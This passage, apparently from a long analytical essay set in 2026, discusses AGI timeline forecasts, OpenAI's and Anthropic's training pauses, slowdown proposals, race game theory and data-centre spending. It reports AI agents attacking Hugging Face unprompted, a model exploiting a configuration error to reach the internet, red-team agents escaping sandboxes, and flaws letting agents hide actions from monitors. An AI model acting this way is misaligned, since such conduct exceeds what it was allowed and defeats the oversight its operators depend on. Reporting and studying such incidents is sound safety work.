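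Counts of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier," the staff statement described earlier, range from 1,134 in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) to more than 1,350.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had asked them to attack the platform. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for the models it was preparing to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made during the pause. Automated monitors now inspect all the text a model produces in the work they cover, and staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes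 of an alert. The monitoring increases the computing that work requires by an estimated 20%. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

Three weeks later a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

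These pauses are poor evidence about the effect of timelines, because a manager who expected AGI in 2070 would also stop a training run whose agents kept breaking into other people's systems. The preliminary evidence about Astra is closer to a forecast, but it concerned what one model could do within weeks. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development at that level, and in this case the conditional promise seems to have worked roughly as intended.

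Amodei's reasons combine the two kinds of cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Someone who expected slow progress could treat the same attack as a security lapse at one company.

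He also explains why he didn't support the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view a pause is most useful shortly before the danger, so shorter timelines strengthen the case for one. He considers only how alignment researchers would have used the time. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to negotiate rules, which they now have to do in a hurry.

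Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly.

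On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee for safety. Nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit the speed of development, so Trump could sign it and still oppose a slowdown.

### Objections to slowing down

Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His approach doesn't require rivals to agree, but it relies on each company to notice the danger in its own model and be willing to wait. In February, Anthropic had qualified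 its own promise to do this.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders but would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

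Other critics doubted the motive. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to go public (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*), and a warning that a product is almost too powerful can also advertise it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He also objects to letting the industry police itself.

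Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain as marketing, because the company had already sold its shares and postponing the next model risks disappointing the people who bought them. Marketing could still be a motive, since most employees can't sell their shares until spring and still benefit from a high price.

Whether slower progress would hinder rivals depends on the rule. If every company slowed by the same proportion, the leaders would keep their lead. A capability threshold would stop the leader first, and the companies behind it could catch up. Amodei openly wants to hold China back and supports export controls on chips and measures against the theft of models. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This description ignores his safety argument but is partly right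 about the controls.

### What followed the pauses

By late October OpenAI was training its most advanced models again. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

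OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, while Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Britain's institute found that AI's ability on hacking tasks doubled every five months. At that rate, it grows about 12% in 25 days.

On 30 November both companies proposed more lasting measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He now wants a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

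The most specific part of Amodei's plan would require a company that builds a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which may get longer (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

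A fixed wait slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if the wait were simply added to each one's development time.

| Development time per model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

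A 14-day wait makes almost no difference if development takes 180 days. If AI cuts development to five days, a 60-day wait prevents more than nine tenths of the generations that would otherwise follow, but the company would still build nearly three times as many as it does today. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI similarly objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table overstates the effect of the wait because developers could keep working with their older models. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much more capable".

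Anthropic has also delayed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January or later. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Amodei says no incident prompted these measures, which makes this the clearest case of a company slowing down because of what it expects. But he describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and a six-week delay is short if AGI is even two years away.

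OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

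To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the inverse of their geometric mean, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

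The enforcers in Amodei's plan would need to know which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge this model by model, so official approval could become "safety-washing". The embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them everything that employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid case-by-case judgements about superintelligence by banning it permanently, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules existed.

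Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of Amodei's plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to take a public position on it.

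## How the expectation of early AGI sped up AI development

A company that hurries because it expects AGI soon makes its forecast more likely to come true. If enough companies and investors do this, the expectation can reinforce itself. Shorter timelines draw money and researchers into AI, their work produces new abilities sooner, and people who see those abilities shorten their timelines again.

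New abilities shorten forecasts only if they surprise people. A forecaster who already expected companies to double their spending learns little when larger models arrive on schedule. Forecasts can also shorten before any new model appears. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as useful evidence about AGI because investors have their own money at stake. Some forecasting models also use hardware investment as an input. A forecast that persuades companies to build data centres can therefore influence the next forecast through the spending it caused.

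### How strong the loop is

The strength of this loop depends on how much sooner AGI arrives when people expect it one year sooner. Call that number of years the feedback strength, *g* (not the growth rate from the section on bond yields). Suppose a surprisingly good model brings the expected date forward by one year. Companies respond by spending more, and AGI comes *g* years sooner. Forecasters notice and move their date by another *g* years, companies respond to that, and AGI comes a further *g*² years sooner. The total shift in years is

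1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, the total is two years, half of it from the loop. If *g* is 1 or more, the rounds never get smaller and the sum has no limit. Forecast dates would then move rapidly closer until companies ran out of something they needed, such as chips.

As a rough estimate, suppose AI progress follows training compute, which grows fivefold a year. Doubling spending on compute then moves progress ahead by about five months (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years). If companies doubled their spending because they had come to expect AGI three years sooner, *g* is 0.43/3, or about 0.14. The loop then adds about 17%, so news that would otherwise have shortened forecasts by a year shortens them by a year and two months.

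This feedback loop is too weak to make a baseless belief come true. If a false rumour convinced everyone that AGI was three years nearer, the extra spending would bring it only about half a year nearer. Bringing it three years nearer through compute alone would take 125 times as much spending (5³).

The assumed doubling is probably too large. In the Wachters' investment formula, moving the median date from 2045 to 2031 raises the capital a cloud company wants by 13% if AGI multiplies productivity by 2.7, and by 86% if it multiplies the AI sector's output by 22. Those increases correspond to about four weeks and less than five months of progress, respectively. Dividing these amounts of time by the 14-year shift in the median date gives a *g* of only 0.005 to 0.03.

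But compute may have grown fivefold a year partly because people expected AGI soon. If it would otherwise have grown threefold a year, a doubling of compute equals nearly eight months of growth, and *g* rises to 0.21.

Feedback strength can also be negative, because some people slow down when they expect AGI sooner. If every company responded to a forecast one year shorter by delaying its next model for six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November, *g* would be about −0.12 and the loop would cancel about a tenth of the original shift.

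### AI researchers, chips and electricity

The estimate of 0.14 leaves out better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same chips. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of current AI progress to them. If better algorithms add as much progress as extra compute does, and spending more on chips doesn't lead to them sooner, doubling compute gains only 2.6 months and *g* falls to about 0.07.

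If AI can do AI research, a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers. *AI 2027* measures the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

Suppose AGI is five years away at the current pace, and doubling compute makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast because it lets companies run more AI researchers. Algorithms account for half of all progress, so overall progress becomes 1.25 times as fast. Larger training runs give a company a one-time head start of 2.6 months, while faster research keeps adding to its lead. The remaining work takes 3.8 years at the faster pace, so AGI arrives about 14 months early. If compute doubled because people expected AGI three years sooner, *g* is about 0.39 and the loop adds 64%.

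Even that acceleration would have limits. If the cost of training a model of a given ability had been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the cost might halve only five to ten times before diminishing returns set in. Sarma and colleagues describe a more cautious view, on which a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because limited hardware, data or theoretical insight would hold progress back.

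Shortages of chips and electricity weaken the loop because money speeds up AI only after it has been turned into working computers. If spending doubles but half of the extra money goes on higher chip prices, compute rises by only 50%, which gains three months and lowers *g* from 0.14 to 0.08. If a new data centre has to wait four years for electricity, money committed to it today can't speed up the arrival of AGI that is three years away. But shortages also strengthen the loop in one way. When everyone's compute grows more slowly, each extra chip puts its owner further ahead in time, though extra money buys fewer chips.

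### How the laboratories began

The leading AI laboratories grew partly out of the small community that first worried about AGI. MIRI, formerly called the Singularity Institute, ran conferences called the Singularity Summit. According to *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), one of these gave Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg the chance to pitch DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its biggest backer. Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* reports that Yudkowsky also influenced Thiel's early AI investments and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk also put seed money into DeepMind.

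DeepMind's progress then helped create a rival. Hagey traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's achievements. Remmelt notes that Musk attended a 2015 Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Anthropic's early investors included Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested $500 million.

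These cases show that worrying about AGI can help start the companies that build it. They are weaker evidence that short timelines have the same effect, because most of these people thought AGI was possible and important but didn't expect it within a few years.

The conferences and introductions may also have mattered little. Large technology companies began competing for neural-network researchers after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's founders could probably have found other money within a few years. OpenAI's founders included wealthy people who were already alarmed by DeepMind, and commercial rivals had their own reasons to catch up with DeepMind. Without the introductions, similar laboratories would most likely have started somewhat later, perhaps with leaders who cared less about safety.

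The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, because the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, published its reasons. One was that transformative AI might arrive early. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that its AI work would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be far more influential than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

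Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

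Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI probably didn't bring AGI much closer. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already running, and its original funders had offered up to $1 billion. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have had to raise money and create its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

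Another participant replied that research is a gamble, and more money buys more attempts. In their example, each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could otherwise have spent only $50 million, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of at least one success from 39% to 55%. If it could have spent $1 billion, the extra money would raise that chance by about 0.001 percentage points. The first commenter, who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison because investors there had paid for a good story and smaller milestones.

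Those who think the grant mattered more point to its effect on people. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that $30 million, about 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment, was too little to be what OpenAI wanted, and that it was getting an endorsement from a leading funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of that funder's other AI safety grants combined.

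Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Remmelt that the effect of the money was tiny. But he guessed that people who joined OpenAI for altruistic reasons had brought AGI forward by six months to three years, which he acknowledged was more than most people he talked to believed. He didn't think the grant was the reason most of them joined. He still thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat bought influence over OpenAI's safety work.

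If Greenblatt's estimate is right, talent has mattered at least as much to the loop as a doubling of spending would. But the estimate is one person's guess, and it depends on who would otherwise have taken those jobs. Karnofsky, quoted in the same thread, answered that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He also thought a company in OpenAI's place would probably have cared less about the dangers.

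### Why firms race towards something they fear

Expecting AGI sooner can also make a company move existing money from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between the two. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

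The time gained from this shift would be small compared with the safety work lost. A firm that cuts safety from 20% of its budget to 10% halves its safety work and spends an eighth more on speed, which at fivefold annual growth gains it less than four weeks.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the risk of catastrophe is too high, but firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

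Suppose safe AGI would be worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe would be worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that stays out while others race expects −80. If it joins four equally matched rivals, it has a one in five chance of winning and expects 0.2 × 60 − 80 = −68. Racing is better for each firm, although all of them would prefer that nobody raced, which would leave each with 0.

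This helps explain why the head of an AI company might warn about AGI, ask for regulation and keep building. Rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to neglect safety, so a firm can want them for selfish reasons. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down, as can a cautious, publicly funded project.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm then has enough for both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two or three developers and reduce it in one with ten.

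Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker result for two players in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. Each must decide whether to deploy AGI now or wait. In a simplified version of his argument, *V* is the prize, *I* is the cost of deploying, *p* is the chance of ruin, and *D* is what ruin costs each player. The expected payoffs are:

- deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*
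- wait while the rival deploys: −*pD*

Because *pD* appears in both lines, it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying is better whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *I*, however large the loss from ruin. With a prize of $1 trillion, a cost of $50 billion, a 20% chance of ruin and a loss of $10 trillion, deploying is worth −$1.25 trillion and waiting is worth −$2 trillion. If the loss doubles, both figures fall by $2 trillion and deploying is still better by $750 billion.

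Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though the expected value is negative. In one example, a player with no rival would deploy only for a prize above about $2.6 trillion, but a player facing a rival would deploy for any prize above $62.5 billion. The suicide region lies between these two figures. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper figure to about $5.1 trillion, so a worse catastrophe widens the region instead of deterring players.

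Tan offers two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys liable for 2*D*, the total loss of both players, so that ruin no longer hurts both equally. Nobody could collect after an extinction, but he argues that the threat could still deter a developer that can't tell beforehand how bad a failure would be. The second is to make the winner share the prize. In the example, the winner would have to give up about 47% of it to remove the advantage of going first, because the cost of deploying is so small compared with the prize.

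The cancellation depends on each player being sure that the other will deploy. If there is a 10% chance that the rival also holds back, waiting avoids a tenth of the expected ruin. In the example, a player should then wait if ruin would cost it more than $37.5 trillion. Since even a small chance of restraint can make players wait when the potential catastrophe is very large, treaties and credible commitments could matter even between distrustful rivals. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when players choose before the race starts and the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, short timelines make racing more attractive because each player becomes more certain that its rival is about to deploy.

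Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked Hugging Face are evidence against a strict version of this claim, though the pauses were short.

Both models may exaggerate the value of being first. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that the contest between countries may depend less on who builds the smartest AI system first than on who puts AI to work across the economy. If coming second is still worth a lot, a rival's progress is a weaker reason to hurry.

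### A published forecast and its readers

*AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them AI escapes human control. The scenario is described in its own text as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and as an attempt at accuracy. The text also denies any attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that the events won't happen. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

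Readers may respond to a forecast in ways its authors don't want. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leaders of an American company keep using a model that their safety researchers distrust, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in May 2025 while discussing the AI arms race with China. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

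Some readers concluded that *AI 2027* had failed as a warning, since Vance came away thinking about China. Others saw success in a vice president treating a pause as conceivable. The scenario doesn't seem to have created his view of the race, since he gave his Paris speech two months before its publication, and the congressional commission's call for a race to AGI came even earlier. It may have made the race more vivid to him, or it may have introduced a reason to stop.

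The scenario could also have attracted money. *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, lists a venture capitalist on the team whose firm had invested early in Anthropic. A forecast of imminent AGI could raise the value of that stake. But this isn't evidence that the scenario was a sales pitch, since Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns and the scenario can end with everyone dead.

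Little direct evidence shows how investors respond to forecasts of this kind. Before another paper on AI progress was published, its corresponding author worried that it would draw money into the AI race, but he later said in a forum discussion that this hadn't really happened. Venture capitalists who heard that AI companies' revenue might grow a hundredfold in five years mostly wanted to fund start-ups that build applications on other companies' models. Almost none of their firms had enough money to invest in the big laboratories. He noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when the paper came out. He also found that people who took short timelines seriously nearly always came to worry about the risks.

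Application start-ups still contribute to the loop, because they pay the laboratories for access to models. If they spent 30% of their funding on this access, $1 billion of venture capital would bring the laboratories $300 million in revenue, but they could spend only what was left after running costs on new models. The comment is also only about the investors who contacted one author, not the technology companies and large funds that pay for data centres, which probably have better information than a published paper could give them.

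In late 2025, Kokotajlo's group changed its forecast to later dates. According to the Irish Examiner, the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in about 2034. The hyperscalers nevertheless kept raising their spending plans. If the original forecast had been a major cause of that spending, the change should have had some effect, though contracts signed earlier could have hidden it for a year or more.

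### Moore's law and "deep hype"

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that helped to make itself come true. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. Chip makers came to use the trend as a schedule. A company designing a chip to be made two years later needed its suppliers to have new machines ready by then, and each company expected to lose customers if it fell behind rivals who kept to the schedule. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what every part of the process had to achieve and when.

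Moore's law coordinated engineers around a shared expectation, but that expectation had to change when the engineering became harder. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, and progress later slowed further as components approached the size of atoms. The industry could tell every year or two whether it was on schedule. AGI has no specification that would allow such a check, so a shared date is less useful to suppliers and a missed one is easier to explain away. Targets for training compute or chip supply are more like Moore's law.

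*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which nobody can test now. Unlike ordinary hype, it can survive a disappointing product because its supporters can reinterpret a vague goal. Uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will come and what it will be worth also lets different investors imagine different rewards. Venture capitalists are used to funding companies with no profits, so they supply money that keeps the promise credible, and the promise attracts more money.

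This loop is nearly the same, except that the money may strengthen belief in AGI without bringing it any closer. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI lacks both a clear definition and demonstrated technical feasibility. If AGI is infeasible, *g* is zero however much people spend, but if it is feasible, the same promises and investments do bring it closer.

His evidence is statements and documents by leading promoters of AGI, which can show how they talk about the future but not how much investment that talk caused. The concept also fits distant or undated promises better than short timelines, because anyone can check in 2028 whether a 2027 forecast came true. Forecasters can revise a date before it arrives, as Kokotajlo has done in both directions, but each revision is public.

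Belsunces Gonçalves links deep hype to a political programme that treats democratic regulation as obsolete and private companies as the rightful stewards of technology. That programme fits some believers in AGI, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Belsunces Gonçalves cites, but not others, such as MIRI, which expects AGI fairly soon and wants governments to stop it.

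## How much was caused by beliefs rather than by better models and growing sales

The loop between forecasts and spending matters only if forecasts change spending. Between 2020 and 2026, AGI timelines shortened, models improved and AI companies' sales grew, and each helped to cause the others. Better models attract customers and persuade people that AGI is near. Sales pay for the chips that train the next model.

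Sales also change forecasts directly. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that revenue growth is the most direct evidence that AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade, because using this evidence requires fewer assumptions than comparing computers with brains. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the revenue would look the same if AI were useful but narrow, or if investors were in a bubble.

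Better models can both shorten forecasts and increase sales, so a correlation between forecasts and spending is almost no evidence that the forecasts caused the spending. Suppose each new generation of models moves the expected date of AGI a year earlier and also brings in $50 billion of new orders, and companies build exactly what customers order. A chart would show spending rising by $50 billion for each year that forecasts shortened, even though the forecasts had no effect on it.

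Four kinds of evidence are more useful: periods when forecasts and spending moved in opposite directions, differences between companies that saw the same models, the order in which things happened, and the reasons people gave.

### When forecasts moved later and spending kept rising

Over 2025, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI more than two years further into the future, but companies still planned to spend more. In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald, compared with the $381 billion that those four and Oracle together spent in 2025. Between June and October 2026, forecast dates moved closer, but the four companies' plans for 2026 fell from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion because suppliers delivered late to Microsoft.

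Company valuations didn't follow AGI forecasts either. They fell in October and November, while the forecasts were getting shorter. On 29 October the same four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after publishing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors worried about cash flow and, at Alphabet, about slower growth in search advertising. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell in early November.

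These reversals are evidence against a large, quick effect of forecasts on spending. They are weaker evidence against a slow effect, because lead times are long and some spending in 2026 may reflect the short timelines forecast in early 2025.

David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, interpreted the 2025 reversal in the opposite way. He argued that the probability of AGI implied by spending on data centres was diverging from the probability implied by scientists' reasoning. Progress had seemed to slow with GPT-5, and well-known researchers were giving later dates for AGI. Yet companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new data centres, while OpenAI's sales were running at about $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $5 billion. Cahn concluded that only AGI could justify the proposals.

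He made an exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which he thought mostly wanted to sell the AI that already existed. The debt-funded "second push" came from Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips.

Sales have grown a great deal since Cahn's estimate. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year, more than 13 times the rate he cited. Cahn also doubted that computing power was worth stockpiling, because chips lose value. But CoreWeave reports that rents for its older chips rose 30–50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). CoreWeave has an interest in reporting this, but a shortage would raise rents in this way.

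Wang and Chen give a condition that can be used to check how much of the spending needs AGI. In each year, a company's AI revenue has to satisfy

AI revenue ≥ capex / *L* + running costs + *rK*

where *L* is the useful life of the equipment, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the required return. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan about $590 billion of capex for 2026. With a six-year life and a 15% return, that one year of spending has to bring in about $187 billion a year before running costs.

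The three companies probably earn about $136 billion a year from AI cloud services. This estimate uses figures from Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, the three companies had 61% of the market, and AI services made up about a third of it. (The estimate assumes that a third of each company's cloud sales are AI services.)

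AI revenue would have to grow by more than a third to justify the 2026 spending, and by even more to cover electricity, staff and the larger spending planned for 2027. The whole cloud market grew 55% in the past year. Investors therefore need to expect several more years of fast growth, but they don't need to expect AGI.

Cahn's argument works better for the largest proposals. At an assumed $50 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost $12.5 trillion and would have to bring in about $4 trillion a year. A reader replied that AI could be worth that much without being AGI, if it cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raised its $110 trillion output by 3%. Those gains come to $3.85 trillion, but AI companies would have to collect all of it, leaving nothing for their customers. A plan of that size, which nobody has yet paid for, does seem to need something close to AGI.

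### Companies that saw the same models

The large technology companies could all see the same models in 2025 and 2026, but their leaders disagreed about AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that claiming to have reached AGI was just benchmark hacking, and that he would look for AI's effects in economic growth instead. Meta describes its aim as personal superintelligence.

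The capex figures below for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's capex and the cash flows come from Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Microsoft's growth is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | −$33.5 billion |
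| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft's spending grew most slowly, which fits the idea that belief matters. But Amazon's grew fastest, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends it entirely by pointing to customers. Amazon also now spends the most beyond what its business generates, so Cahn's way of separating believers from sceptics, by their need for outside money, no longer worked by 2026. Microsoft also started from a high level, and spent 49% of its revenue on capex in the quarter, compared with 39% at Amazon and 40% at Alphabet. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that nearly all of the roughly $80 billion Microsoft planned for 2025 was for AI data centres.

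More fundamentally, the comparison is flawed because the companies are not independent. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. So Microsoft, though sceptical, was building partly for a customer that expected AGI soon. Alphabet is also hard to classify, since its executives didn't mention superintelligence on their October earnings call, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, thinks powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.

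Apple is the clearest low spender. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that spending at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft shifted upwards from 2023, but that Apple's had no comparable increase. Apple doesn't rent computing to other companies, so it has no cloud orders to fill, and its low spending would make sense even if its managers expected AGI in 2028. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the others might spend so much whatever they believe, because a few very rich companies hold most of the capital and have few other investments that look as attractive.

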